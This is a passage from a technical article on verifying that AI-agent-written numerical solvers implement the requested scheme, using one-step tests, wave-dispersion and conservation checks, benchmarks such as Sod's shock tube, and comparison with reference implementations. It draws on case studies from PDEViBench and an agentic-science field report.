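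The tester should check the stresses as well as the displacements. Linghu and Wang cite a program that used plane strain in place of plane stress. A linear displacement would come out right under either model, but the stress could be wrong. For a material with a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, stretched in one direction and held fixed in the other, the stress along the stretch would be 22 percent too high.

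### The response to a single wave

Heat conduction in the rod only smooths the temperature profile. For equations that describe travelling waves, such as u_t + cu_x = 0, schemes of the same order can differ in how fast the waves travel and how quickly they fade.

Suppose the user asks for second-order central differences and the agent uses a second-order upwind formula, which takes its values only from the side the wave comes from. Both pass an order test. To separate them, the tester fills a periodic grid with a single wave e^(ikx) and calls the derivative routine. The exact derivative is ik times the wave. The program returns iκ'/Δx times the wave, where κ' is the modified wavenumber and should be close to κ = kΔx. For a formula with coefficients aⱼ, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-linear analysis of dispersion relation preservation for nonlinear schemes*, give it as

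κ'(κ) = −i Σ aⱼ e^(ijκ).

The real part of κ' determines the wave's speed, and the imaginary part determines its damping. For a wave eight grid points long, κ is 0.785. The central difference gives κ' = 0.707, so the wave travels at 90 percent of the correct speed and keeps its height. The upwind formula gives κ' = 0.914 − 0.086i, so the wave travels at 116 percent of the correct speed and loses half its height by the time the exact wave has moved one wavelength.

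Shock-capturing schemes need a different procedure because their coefficients depend on the data, so κ' has no formula. WENO schemes are the best-known example. Pirozzoli's approximate dispersion relation, as Xu and colleagues describe it, measures κ' in four steps:

1. Start with a single wave of wavenumber κ on a periodic grid.
2. Run the scheme for a very short time τ.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficient at the same wavenumber before and after the run, v̂₀ and v̂.
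4. Compute κ' = (iΔx/cτ) ln(v̂/v̂₀), and repeat for other wavenumbers.

The time integrator adds its own error, and some grid sizes produce false jumps in the results. Xu and colleagues describe an improvement by Mao and others that avoids time stepping by applying the spatial formula once to the starting wave. To avoid the jumps, Mao and others suggest using twice a large prime as the number of grid points, or averaging over many starting positions of the wave. Readers can copy the settings in *WENO interpolation-based and upwind-biased schemes with free-stream preservation* (2018), which are a wave of height 0.01 and a periodic domain with 122 points, twice the prime 61.

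*Data-driven optimized high-order WENO schemes with low-dissipation and low-dispersion* (2025) uses Pirozzoli's approach to compare new schemes by their curves of wave speed and damping. A tester can use the same curves to check which scheme a program contains, if curves for the requested scheme are available. The method measures only the wave that the tester put in, not the waves of other lengths that a nonlinear scheme also generates.

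Short waves best distinguish schemes of the same order. According to *Constructing high-order discontinuity-capturing schemes with linear-weight polynomials and boundary variation diminishing algorithm* (2018), WENO schemes behave like their underlying linear schemes on long waves but usually lose accuracy on short ones. A program that has replaced WENO with the linear formula would therefore look right on a long wave but too accurate on a short one. The paper's own schemes match their linear counterparts almost exactly even on short waves, so a wave test can barely distinguish them from a linear scheme without shock capturing.

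The test can also miss a change in the form of the equations. Jacobs and colleagues use central differences in a skew-symmetric form, which averages different ways of writing the flow terms to make the calculation more stable. For a wave carried at constant speed, these ways of writing the terms are equivalent, so a program that dropped the skew-symmetric form would give identical results.

Measuring the speed at which groups of waves travel is not a good test of the time integrator when the time step is small. Xu and colleagues compared forward Euler with third- and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods at a Courant number of 0.01, meaning that a wave crosses a hundredth of a grid cell per step. All three gave almost the same speeds. At a Courant number of 0.1, forward Euler was visibly worse.

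### Quantities that should not change

Some schemes keep a physical quantity exactly constant, while others of the same order keep it only approximately constant. A tester can check that quantity over a long run, even without a known solution.

In a rod with insulated ends and a conductivity k that varies along it, a program can difference the heat flow k u_x directly, so that whatever leaves one cell enters the next. Or it can expand the equation by the product rule into k u_xx + k_x u_x and difference each part. Both versions can be second order, but only the first keeps the total heat constant to rounding error, so a tester can tell them apart by comparing the total heat at the start and end. The difference is also easy to see in the source code, where the expanded version has a separate term for the slope of k.

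The total heat cannot identify the time integrator, because Crank–Nicolson, Heun's method and backward Euler all conserve it if the spatial formula does. A conservation test can also miss changes to shock-capturing schemes. *High-Order Oscillation-Eliminating Hermite WENO Method for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws* (2024) adds damping to a WENO-type scheme that stores both an average and a slope for each cell. The damping reduces the slopes near jumps without changing the averages, and the paper proves that the scheme keeps its original order. A program without the damping would pass both a conservation test and an order test on a smooth solution, so the tester needs a problem with a shock to detect the omission.

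Running time backwards is a better test for Crank–Nicolson. The tester takes some steps forward, changes the sign of Δt and takes the same number back. Crank–Nicolson returns to its starting values because R(z) × R(−z) = 1. For Heun's method the product is 1 + z⁴/4, and for backward Euler it is 1/(1 − z²). On y' = −y with a starting value of 1, ten steps of 0.1 forward and ten back give 1 for Crank–Nicolson, 1.00025 for Heun's method and 1.106 for backward Euler. On the rod, a single step each way is better because the backward run can magnify rounding errors enormously.

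Methods with this symmetry have only even powers of the step size in their modified equations, as *A new construction of modified equations for variational integrators* (2024) notes for the implicit midpoint rule. Crank–Nicolson also has this symmetry, which is why its scaled errors in the first table settled much faster than Heun's.

For equations that describe oscillations, the tester can follow the energy over many periods. On x'' = −x with a step of h = 0.1, Crank–Nicolson keeps the energy constant apart from rounding. Heun's method multiplies it by 1 + h⁴/4 at each step, an increase of only 0.0025 percent, but after 10,000 steps the energy has grown by 28 percent. Backward Euler loses practically all of the energy over the same run.

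Neither time reversal nor the energy of this oscillator can distinguish Crank–Nicolson from the implicit midpoint rule. *Time-symmetric integration in astrophysics* (2017) derives modified equations for both methods to examine how they treat energy on nonlinear problems, where they differ. The midpoint rule exactly preserves any conserved quantity that is quadratic in the unknowns, such as the energy of a freely spinning body, while Crank–Nicolson generally preserves it only approximately.

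### Counting the work

Counting routine calls per step can reveal a program's scheme even when its output does not. The tester puts one counter in the routine that calculates the right-hand side (DU for the rod) and another in the routine that solves linear systems. Forward Euler calculates the right-hand side once per step, Heun's method twice and the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method four times. None of these methods calls the linear solver, whereas a program that is supposed to use Crank–Nicolson with a direct solver should call it once per step.

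Counting evaluations of the right-hand side is particularly good at exposing an iteration that stops too early. Suppose a program is said to solve the Crank–Nicolson equations by repeated substitution. On 20 intervals with Δt = 0.01, reducing the shortest-wavelength error by a factor of 10⁸ takes about 85 passes. If the program makes only two evaluations in every time step, whatever the starting temperatures, the loop is making a single pass and the program is using Heun's method.

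The growth of the iteration count can expose a replaced linear solver, even though the temperatures stay the same. With Δt fixed at 0.1 and the same reduction in error, the simple iterative methods need the following numbers of sweeps:

| Grid intervals | Gauss–Seidel | Jacobi |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 79 |
| 40 | 146 | 293 |
| 80 | 573 | 1,146 |

Each doubling of the grid resolution nearly quadruples the number of iterations. With the conjugate gradient method, a standard choice for such systems, the number would roughly double. A good multigrid solver, which works on a series of coarser grids, would need about the same number of cycles each time. If a user asked for multigrid and the count quadruples, the code is either using a different solver or has a serious fault in its multigrid solver.

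Direct solvers have no iterations to count, so the tester has to time them. Elimination takes time proportional to the number of grid points if it exploits the rod's tridiagonal matrix, and to the cube of that number if it treats the matrix as full. The difference may not show until the grid has several hundred points.

The counts alone do not identify a scheme. Heun's method and the explicit midpoint method both use two evaluations per step, and Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler both need one linear solve. Combining the counts with the one-step test can distinguish more schemes than either check alone, because schemes can match in work but differ in stability function, or the reverse. When the program calls a library routine by name for its linear solver, looking up the routine and its settings is quicker. Counting is worthwhile when the solver depends on a setting that the program selects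 automatically, or when the log contains iteration counts that the tester cannot independently confirm.

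## Benchmark problems with known solutions

A benchmark problem needs only the program's ordinary inputs, whereas many of the earlier tests need special access, such as an input for a source term or a routine that the tester can call separately. The tester picks a problem whose exact solution is known, runs the program on it and compares the output with that solution. The cooling rod whose initial temperature is sin x is one example.

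Freno and colleagues note that exact solutions take almost no effort to use but test only a small part of what a code has to do. They exist mainly for simplified problems, in which some terms of the equation vanish or stay constant. The rod benchmark has no varying conductivity, heat source or changing end temperature, so a program could handle any of these with a different scheme and still pass.

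Benchmarks have a clear advantage over manufactured solutions when the solution contains a jump, such as a shock wave. NETL's *MMS Procedure Overview*, part of the manual for a US national laboratory's flow code, tells users not to manufacture solutions with discontinuities. Grier, Alyanak and colleagues (2014), in *Numerical integration techniques for discontinuous manufactured solutions*, call using them an open research issue. Many flow codes store cell averages, so the tester has to average the exact solution and the source term over each cell, and standard integration rules are inaccurate in a cell that contains a jump. In one example, the observed order of the midpoint rule was 4.00, then −0.02, then 3.04 on successive refinements. They got steady first-order results from a first-order flow code only after splitting the affected cells along the jump. Exact solutions with shocks need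 no source term, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Three smooth problems

The earlier rod examples showed that a decaying heat mode exposes backward Euler in place of Crank–Nicolson if the time step is large enough. A jump in the rod's starting temperature can also expose the substitution. Suppose the temperature is 1 between π/4 and 3π/4 and zero elsewhere. The exact solution is a sum of decaying sines and is smooth at any later time. With 200 intervals and Δt = 0.1, Crank–Nicolson retains about 98 percent of the shortest wave after ten steps, so jagged oscillations appear where the jumps were. Backward Euler removes that wave almost completely in one step. A smooth computed curve therefore suggests backward Euler, unless the program deliberately starts with a few backward Euler steps before switching to Crank–Nicolson.

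The Taylor–Green vortex is a standard benchmark for incompressible flow. In two dimensions its velocities are sin(x) cos(y) e^(−2νt) and −cos(x) sin(y) e^(−2νt), where ν is the viscosity. Comparing the computed decay rate with the exact one reveals a wrong viscosity or a first-order time integrator. But the advection terms in this flow are ½ sin(2x) e^(−4νt) and ½ sin(2y) e^(−4νt), and the pressure balances them exactly. A program whose advection routine returned zero would still compute the right velocities and get only the pressure wrong.

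Adding a constant drift tests the advection formula, because the vortex must then move across the grid without changing shape. With a drift speed of 1, 64 cells across a width of 2π and ν = 0.01, first-order upwinding adds an artificial viscosity of roughly 0.05 in the drift direction. The vortex would decay several times too fast, revealing that the code uses upwinding instead of a second-order advection formula.

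The Kepler orbit, a planet circling a fixed star, tests time integrators for mechanics. Suppose the user asks for semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first and then moves the planet with the new velocity, whereas forward Euler uses the old velocity. The two programs can differ by the order of two lines, and both methods are first order. Semi-implicit Euler keeps the angular momentum exactly constant, while forward Euler increases it at every step. With 1,000 steps per orbit, forward Euler enlarges a circular orbit by about 7 percent in the first period and by about 50 percent after ten.

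A circular orbit of radius 1 is a poor test of the force law. A program that used an inverse-cube law instead of the inverse-square law would produce the same circle, because both forces equal 1 at that distance. An elongated orbit would reveal the substitution because the distance varies along it.

### Burgers' equation and the wrong shock speed

Burgers' equation without viscosity is u_t + (u²/2)_x = 0. For smooth solutions it is equivalent to u_t + u u_x = 0, so a program based on either form may pass a test with a smooth manufactured solution. The two forms behave differently at a shock.

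Start with u = 1 on the left and u = 0 on the right. The exact shock moves at speed ½, the average of the two values. Now suppose the program uses first-order upwinding on the second form:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ − (Δt/Δx) Uⱼ(Uⱼ − Uⱼ₋₁)

Uⱼ is zero to the right of the jump and the difference is zero to the left, so the computed solution never changes. The shock stays where it started on every grid. A self-convergence test would not reveal the error, because all the runs agree.

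The same fault occurs in research codes. *Convergence Properties of Finite-Difference Hydrodynamics Schemes in the Presence of Shocks* examines a scheme that tracks internal energy instead of total energy, as astrophysical codes commonly do. Once shocks form, the scheme converges to incorrect solutions if the user shrinks the artificial smearing of the shock along with the grid, which is the usual practice. A user who asked for a conservative scheme but was given this one needs a shock benchmark to see the difference in the results.

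Reversing the data, with u = −1 on the left and u = 1 on the right, makes the exact solution spread out into a ramp. Some shock-capturing schemes keep the jump in place unless they include a correction called an entropy fix. If the jump persists, the program probably omits it.

### What a jump does to the order test

Linear advection, u_t + au_x = 0, moves any initial profile at speed a without changing its shape. With a smooth profile, it distinguishes between schemes very well. Greenough and Rider (2003), in *A Quantitative Comparison of Numerical Methods for the Compressible Euler Equations*, sent a bell-shaped density pulse twice around a periodic domain. They compared a second-order Godunov scheme, which computes the flow between neighbouring cells from the jump at their boundary, with a fifth-order WENO scheme. The Godunov scheme's average error was 60 times larger on 100 cells and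 about 4,000 times larger on 400 cells. On the two finest grids, the observed order was 1.91 for the Godunov scheme and 4.88 for WENO.

With a square wave, most of this difference in order disappears. In the modified equation, the leading error term of a scheme of order p is proportional to Δxᵖ times a derivative of order p + 1. After time t, such a term has smeared the jump over a distance proportional to

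(Δxᵖ t)^(1/(p+1)).

Inside this layer, the error is a fixed fraction of the jump no matter how fine the grid is. The mean absolute error is therefore proportional to the layer's width and converges with an observed order of p/(p+1).

Banks, Aslam and Rider (2008), in *On sub-linear convergence for linearly degenerate waves in capturing schemes*, derived this rate more rigorously and confirmed it in examples from simple waves to multidimensional gas flow. The rate applies to linear discontinuities, which the flow carries along without sharpening. Shocks sharpen themselves, so the smeared layer stops growing and the error converges at first order.

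The table compares three formal orders. The front width is the distance over which the solution rises from 10 to 90 percent of the jump. It is estimated from the leading error term after the wave has crossed 100 cells. The time step is half the time the wave takes to cross a cell, except for the fifth-order scheme, where the time error is negligible.

| Formal order | Error reduction per halving, smooth wave | Error reduction per halving, square wave | Observed order at the jump | Front width |
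|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 18 cells |
| 2 | 4 | 1.59 | 0.67 | 7 cells |
| 5 | 32 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 3 cells |

The convergence rate also depends on the error norm. The root mean square error converges at half these rates, giving orders of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. The largest error does not converge, because some grid point always lies inside the layer.

Measured orders can be even closer together. Banks and Aslam (2012), in *Richardson Extrapolation for Linearly Degenerate Discontinuities*, estimated orders from sets of three runs, starting with 51,201 grid points. They obtained 0.50 for a first-order upwind scheme and 0.67 for a second-order one. A second-order scheme with a limiter gave values from 0.48 to 0.60, depending on the refinement ratio. A user who asked for the limited scheme and received the first-order one could not have detected the substitution with this test.

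For a two-dimensional wave equation with a disc-shaped plateau as the initial condition, the limited second-order scheme gave orders of 0.62 to 0.63, and a fourth-order scheme gave 0.64 to 0.66.

Some ways of combining the three runs can give misleading orders. The self-convergence formula given earlier compares the coarse run with the medium, and the medium with the fine. Banks and Aslam show that it recovers p/(p+1) if both refinements use the same ratio. Comparing both finer runs with the coarsest works equally well for smooth solutions, but not here. In the plateau problem, it gave an order of 1.92 for the second-order scheme, which looks like a successful test only by accident. For the fourth-order scheme it gave 3.41, and a third way of pairing the runs gave −0.50.

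### Measuring the front instead

The last column of the table is much easier to use than the observed orders. On a fixed grid, a front of 18 cells is obviously different from one of 7. For first-order upwinding the whole profile is known. With Courant number λ = aΔt/Δx, the scheme behaves like advection with an added diffusivity

ν = aΔx(1 − λ)/2,

and a jump turns into the error-function curve that describes heat spreading between a hot and a cold body. Its width from 10 to 90 percent is about 3.6√(νt). With a = 1, Δx = 0.01, λ = ½ and t = 1, this gives 0.18, or 18 cells.

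The Lax–Wendroff scheme, a standard second-order method that produces the 7-cell front, also overshoots the jump by roughly a quarter of its height. First-order upwinding never overshoots. An overshoot in a program that is supposed to have a limiter means the limiter is missing or inactive.

When no published width is available for the requested scheme, the tester can measure how fast the front widens over a longer run. The width grows as t^(1/(p+1)), where t is time and p is the scheme's order of accuracy. In a run 64 times as long, the front becomes 8 times as wide for a first-order scheme, 4 times for a second-order one and twice for a fifth-order one. The domain has to be long enough to keep neighbouring fronts apart.

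### The Sod shock tube

Sod's problem is probably the best-known benchmark for gas dynamics. A membrane at x = 0.5 separates gas at rest with density 1 and pressure 1 from gas with density 0.125 and pressure 0.1. When the membrane vanishes, a shock moves to the right and a smooth expansion spreads to the left. Between them, a density jump called a contact moves with the gas. The exact solution is known for all later times, and testers usually compare their results with it at t = 0.2.

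Greenough and Rider's two schemes, which differed so sharply on the smooth pulse, gave these average density errors:

| Cells | Second-order Godunov | Fifth-order WENO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82% | 1.58% |
| 200 | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| 400 | 0.26% | 0.45% |

Both schemes converge at slightly less than first order, and the fifth-order scheme has nearly twice the error of the second-order scheme. A tester who assumed that the fifth-order scheme was more accurate would therefore misidentify the programs. The largest error grew under refinement, from 22 to 33 percent for the second-order scheme.

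Sod's shock tube problem can reveal a scheme that gets the shock speed wrong, or a first-order scheme that smears the contact discontinuity over many cells. To tell a second-order scheme from a fifth-order one, the tester needs the known errors for both on the same grid. Run time is another clue, since the fifth-order WENO scheme took about six times as long as the second-order scheme when both ran in the same test program.

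They also used a harder problem by Shu and Osher, in which a shock at three times the speed of sound runs into gas with fine density waves. Up to 800 cells, the two schemes had similar errors. With 1,600 cells or more, enough to resolve the waves behind the shock, the WENO error was lower by a factor of about 1.8. The problem can therefore distinguish the schemes only on a sufficiently fine grid.

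### A wave that crosses one cell per step

A badly chosen time step can make linear advection useless as a test. First-order upwinding computes

Vⱼ = Uⱼ − λ(Uⱼ − Uⱼ₋₁).

If λ = 1, the wave crosses one cell per step and the formula reduces to Vⱼ = Uⱼ₋₁. The program moves every value forward one cell, which gives the exact solution. The added diffusivity aΔx(1 − λ)/2 is zero, and even a square wave keeps its sharp corners.

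Lax–Wendroff reduces to the same shift, so the requested scheme and its substitute give identical output. For one sine wave on 100 cells, the largest errors after one trip around the domain, as a percentage of the wave's height, are:

| Courant number λ | First-order upwind | Lax–Wendroff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 0.31% |
| 0.8 | 3.9% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting λ = 1 produces rounding-level errors on every grid, so a tester could wrongly conclude that a solver running the stated scheme is evaluating the exact formula instead. A tester might still choose λ = 1 because it gives the largest stable time step for both schemes and so needs the fewest steps.

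A Courant number λ of around 0.5 avoids the problem. The tester should confirm the time step the program actually takes, since many solvers set it automatically from the wave speed. A wave speed that varies along the domain also helps, because λ can then equal 1 only at isolated points.

### Roache's objection to single-grid comparisons

Roache criticises much of the older verification literature as haphazard and piecemeal, because it compared results on a single grid with a few exact solutions to greatly simplified problems. Running the benchmark on several grids easily fixes the first fault. The simplification is harder to fix because, although a drifting vortex or an elongated orbit tests one more term, no collection of exact solutions will cover every option in a large program. For smooth problems, a manufactured solution is a better test of the complete equations.

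A single-grid comparison is more useful for detecting a substitution than for general verification, because the tester can often calculate or look up the error that the requested scheme should make, as with Recktenwald's figures for the heat equation. If Lax–Wendroff should give an error of 0.31 percent and the program gives 9.4 percent, one run shows the mismatch. At a jump in the solution, where different schemes show similar observed orders, this comparison is more informative than an order test. It also works on a compiled program that does not accept a source term.

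### First-order upwinding in PDEViBench

In one PDEViBench case, the verdict on the programs depended on the grid. Eight of the benchmark's tasks use an advection–diffusion–reaction equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts while a flow carries it along. These tasks have no exact formula for the solution, so Linghu and Wang compared the programs with a numerical reference computed on a 121×121-point grid. In one experiment, two models each wrote one program per task, and all 16 programs used first-order upwinding directly on the output grid.

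On a grid of 16×16 points, all 16 programs failed the 4 percent error threshold, with errors between 5.7 and 7.9 percent. The same programs all passed on 31×31 points, where their errors were between 2.5 and 3.5 percent.

The finer grid has exactly half the spacing. Comparing the corresponding ends of the two error ranges gives an observed order of about 1.2, and even pairing the largest coarse-grid error with the smallest fine-grid error gives only 1.7. The errors therefore look first order, which the pass on the finer grid does not reveal.

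Linghu and Wang do not say whether the prompt for this experiment prescribed upwinding. If it did, the programs implemented the requested scheme and the threshold was too strict for the grid. If it left the choice open, the programs used a legitimate but inaccurate scheme. Upwinding would be a substitution only if the prompt had requested a different scheme, so the result cannot be counted as 16 detected substitutions.

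In another experiment on the same tasks, the agents had a guide with instructions to compute on an internal mesh four times finer than the output grid, and all 32 runs passed. That refinement would reduce the upwind errors to between 1 and 2 percent, well within the threshold, so an accuracy check could not have ruled out upwinding there either. A tester who relies on a fixed-grid error has to fix the grid used for computation as well as the output grid.

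### Established suites

Several communities maintain collections of benchmarks. For gas dynamics, Greenough and Rider's five problems are a typical set: a smooth pulse, Sod's shock tube, a shock tube with a narrow density peak, Shu and Osher's problem, and two colliding blast waves from a 1984 comparison by Woodward and Colella. The US nuclear weapons laboratories shared a suite of seven problems. A later proposal to expand it covered fluid dynamics, transport processes and the strength of materials under rapid loading.

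Not every problem in these collections has an exact solution. According to the documentation for the flow code Nalu, comparison with benchmark results from other codes is not rigorous, because those results contain numerical errors. Greenough and Rider had no exact solution for the last two problems in their set, so they computed reference solutions with a third scheme to avoid favouring either of the two they were comparing. They used 25,600 cells for Shu and Osher's problem and 6,400 for the blast waves.

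In structural engineering, the best-known collection comes from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation. It contains roughly 30 problems, according to *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007). One of them, LE1, is a thin elliptical plate with a hole, pulled outward along its outer edge. The user specifies plane stress and compares the computed stress at one point on the edge of the hole with a target of 92.7 megapascals.

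This target would not expose the plane-strain substitution described earlier. When only edge forces load a plate like this, the stresses within its plane do not depend on the elastic constants and are the same in plane stress and plane strain. The displacements differ, so comparing them as well can reveal the substitution.

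## Comparing the delivered code with a reference implementation

Few of the problems that users bring have exact solutions. A reference implementation, a separate program trusted to implement the requested method, can supply results for comparison on almost any problem that both programs can run, such as a rod with an irregular heat source. The tester runs both programs on the same problem and looks for the first quantity on which they disagree.

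### Setting up the comparison

For a rod with constant conductivity, Recktenwald's published Crank–Nicolson program could serve as the reference. So could a few lines of the tester's own that solve

(I − (Δt/2)A)V = (I + (Δt/2)A)U

at every step with a library routine, where A is the matrix of the central difference and I is the identity matrix. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Confirm that the reference uses the requested scheme, for instance with the one-step test. A library option called Crank–Nicolson may begin with a few backward Euler steps.
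2. Give both programs the same starting temperatures, boundary values, diffusivity, grid, time step and final time.
3. If either program solves its linear systems iteratively, tighten the stopping tolerance until it no longer affects the result.
4. Write down how large a difference will count as a failure.
5. Make both programs save the curvature DU, the right-hand side of the linear system and the temperatures after every step.
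6. Run both programs and compare the saved quantities in the order of calculation.

The inputs to match include default settings. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a field report led by OpenAI, collects eight projects in which AI agents rewrote or extended research software. In one, agents moved MHCflurry, a neural-network program for immunology, from one machine-learning library to another. Networks that looked identical gave different predictions, partly because the two libraries had different defaults for handling the edges of the data.

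The tester sets the tolerance before the run, because someone who has already seen a gap of half a percent can easily find reasons to accept it. For the rod with 20 intervals and Δt = 0.01, a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ works well. At t = 1, Heun's method differs from the Crank–Nicolson reference by 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, while a program that uses Crank–Nicolson with a direct solver should differ by about 10⁻¹⁴.

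### Why coarse steps reveal more than fine ones

In the first table of errors for the rod, the central difference's error of about 0.2 percent hid the difference between Crank–Nicolson and Heun's method. A reference on the same grid makes the same spatial error, so it drops out when the tester subtracts one result from the other. What remains is the difference between the two time integrators. At t = 1, starting from sin x on 20 intervals, the substitutes differ from the reference by:

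| Time step | Backward Euler | Heun's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.497% | 0.0025% |
| 0.005 | 0.249% | 0.00062% |
| 0.0025 | 0.124% | 0.00016% |

The differences in both columns shrink towards zero because all three schemes converge to the same temperatures. Each time Δt is halved, the difference halves for backward Euler and falls to a quarter for Heun, following the lower of the two formal orders in each comparison. A tester who refines Δt until the programs agree therefore removes the evidence of a substituted method. With Δt = 0.1, backward Euler is 4.9 percent above the reference.

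A jagged starting profile separates the schemes further. If one grid point in the middle of the rod starts at 1 and the rest start at zero, a single step of 0.1 gives −0.337 at that point with the Crank–Nicolson reference, 0.241 with backward Euler and 42.2 with Heun's method. The negative temperature makes no physical sense, but a correct implementation of the requested Crank–Nicolson scheme must reproduce it.

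Comparing the results at every step also helps to find the cause of a disagreement. An order test might not distinguish a program whose loop stops one step early from one that uses backward Euler. The program that stops early matches the reference at every step it takes, whereas backward Euler differs from the first step.

An early difference between the two programs affects every later step of a run. To avoid this, the tester can copy the reference's temperatures into the delivered program before each step, so that each comparison covers only one step. Comparing each step separately also shows whether the delivered program changes scheme partway through a run.

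### When to expect agreement to rounding error

Two programs that solve the same discrete equations should agree to nearly all stored digits. They rarely agree in every digit, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. If they use an iterative linear solver, they agree only to roughly its stopping tolerance.

In an example from Linghu and Wang, two AI agents wrote 128 solvers for 32 tasks without a closed-form solution, and all 128 passed. Twenty-four matched the numerical reference to within 10⁻¹⁰, although only the evaluator had that reference. These programs solved a finite-difference system equivalent to the one behind the reference, rather than copying the answer.

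The other 104 programs were also valid solvers, so this level of agreement is too strict for a benchmark that accepts any method, but a user who specified the scheme, the grid and the time step can require it. If a supposed Crank–Nicolson solver with a direct linear solver agrees with the reference to only four digits on the rod, its discrete equations differ from those of the reference.

The delivered code can match the reference implementation in every digit and still use a different exact linear solver or, on linear problems with constant coefficients, the implicit midpoint rule. To exclude the midpoint rule, the tester can compare the programs on a rod whose conductivity depends on temperature.

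Some programs cannot match the reference to rounding level even when they use the correct method. In a turbulent flow simulation, tiny rounding differences grow until two runs of the same scheme look unrelated, so the tester has to compare the first few steps. Programs that use random numbers need a statistical comparison. By contrast, when an agent made small speed improvements to HI.SIM, a simulator of DNA sequencing data, the acceptance target was byte-identical output.

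### The objection that agreement proves little

The verification literature is critical of code comparison. *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, a Sandia report by Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, calls its use for validation "improper and dangerous". The report is milder about code verification, accepting that one can argue for some benefit but concluding that higher-quality verification tasks should take precedence.

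In the rod problem, two programs that use the same wrong diffusivity agree to within rounding error. A disagreement between two programs does not by itself show which one is wrong, and the reference also has numerical errors.

These objections concern whether a program is correct, but a user checking for a substituted scheme wants to know whether the program computes what Crank–Nicolson computes. The reference's discretisation error is useful here because the requested scheme should produce exactly the same error on the same grid. A reference with no error, such as the exact solution, would make the schemes harder to tell apart.

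This reply works only if the reference uses the requested scheme, so the procedure starts by checking this. Trucano and colleagues' order of priority still applies to everything else. The tester still needs a manufactured solution to find the wrong diffusivity that both programs share.

A mismatch needs investigation before anyone calls it a substitution, because ordinary coding mistakes also cause mismatches. The comparison can also be faulty. HelixForge, a project described in the field report, inserts known mutations into sequencing data. An audit in that project raised a false alarm because it used only a sample of the data, and the agent responded by changing the program, which had not caused the problem.

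### Why the reference must come from somewhere else

If the agent that delivered the rod solver also writes the reference, and it believes that one pass of repeated substitution is enough to solve the Crank–Nicolson equations, it will probably use one pass in both programs. Both then compute Heun's method and agree to rounding error. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) found shared mistakes of this kind between the agent's tests and its code in 28.5 percent of 249 failed runs.

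The safest reference is a published program or an established library. If neither is available, someone who has not seen the delivered code can write a short reference from the textbook formula. A second AI model is a better checker than the model that wrote the code, but it may have learned the same habits from the same tutorials. The MHCflurry contributors had Claude Code and Codex take turns writing and reviewing, and found that the two caught different errors. They still judged the result by comparing its predictions with the original program's on 315 test combinations.

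### A correlation of 0.991 and a replaced rule

Few published cases describe a reference implementation exposing a substituted method in a differential-equation solver. The most detailed cases involve other kinds of scientific software. The figures in the field report come from the contributors, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce all of them.

In one case from statistics, GPT-5.2 rewrote the R package bayesm in Rust, and agents then added a version of its extension, bayesm.HART. The original package fits Bayesian models, typically in economics, and the extension uses decision trees to relate people's preferences to their characteristics.

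The original HART shrinks the tree effects towards zero, adapting the amount of shrinkage to the scale of each coefficient during estimation. The rewrite used one fixed constant for every coefficient. The equivalent in a solver would be replacing a rule that sets a parameter during the run with a hard-coded number.

Both programs used the same bank data, with 946 respondents and 14 coefficients, and the same prior settings. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.991. The separation between the groups of interest was 1.91 in the rewrite and 2.10 in the original, compared with only 0.11 in a simpler linear model.

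Comparing the coefficients one by one revealed the defect. The contributors allowed each coefficient's mean to differ by up to a quarter of a standard deviation, the tolerance they used throughout the project. Eleven of the 14 differences exceeded that tolerance, and the coefficient of most interest was off by 1.20.

Correlation did not detect this difference because it ignores any constant shift or overall scaling. For a rod with an initial temperature of sin x, it could not distinguish Crank–Nicolson from backward Euler. Both methods produce multiples of sin x, so their temperatures have a correlation of exactly 1 even when they differ by 4.9 percent.

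To confirm the cause, the contributors varied the constant. The model explained 6.3 percent of the variation in the main coefficient with a tighter value, 15.2 percent with the default and 27.2 percent with a looser value, compared with 21.4 percent for the original. Someone could therefore have tuned the constant to match that one figure, but none of the settings the contributors tried brought all 14 coefficients within the tolerance. Once the rewrite used the adaptive rule again, changing the old constant no longer affected the percentage of variation explained.

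Even a comparison of individual means can miss an error. The agents had also added a new sampling algorithm to bayesm, and its means agreed with the reference's while a covariance parameter was biased. The contributors found the bias by simulation-based calibration, which repeatedly draws a true parameter value, simulates data from it and records where the true value ranks among the sampler's results. If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely. Like a manufactured solution, the test starts from a known answer and does not need a second program.

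The choice of test problem also affected whether the comparison revealed a defect. Another defect in the same sampler inverted the scales it used for its steps. The results still agreed with the reference on a model whose parameters all had similar spreads, but the sampler failed to converge on a model where one parameter's spread was about nine times that of the others.

### Following one input through both programs

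The rustar-aligner project is a Rust rewrite of STAR, a widely used bioinformatics program of more than 20,000 lines that takes short stretches of RNA sequence, called reads, and finds where each belongs in a genome. Contributors used Claude Code for the rewrite and measured progress by the share of reads for which the two programs gave the same result.

The agents stopped making progress at about 90 percent agreement. Several bugs overlapped, so correcting one made the score worse, and the agents then undid the correction. The overall score showed that the programs differed, but not what to change next.

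The contributors overcame this by letting the agent add debugging output to both STAR and the rewrite. They could then follow a single read through both programs and see the step at which they diverged. One difference they found was that the rewrite used "greater than or equal" in a comparison where STAR uses "greater than". This matters only when two values are exactly equal, so it rarely affected the output. The tracing also showed that the agent had based some decisions on parts of STAR's code that do not run for short reads.

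On 10,000 yeast reads, agreement was 99.815 percent for single reads and 99.883 percent for paired reads. These figures exclude arbitrary choices between equally good positions, which can differ without either program being wrong. Running the rewrite inside a standard analysis pipeline then revealed more differences, including an offset that doubled the reported average quality. The first comparison did not cover average quality, so it could not have revealed this error.

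To apply this approach to the rod, the tester prints the values at one grid point from both programs during a single step, because the final temperatures alone are not enough to locate the fault. If DU agrees but the right-hand side of the linear system does not, the time average may use a wrong weight. If the whole system agrees but the new temperatures do not, the fault is in the linear solver, which may be stopping after one iteration.

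### Comparing the source code

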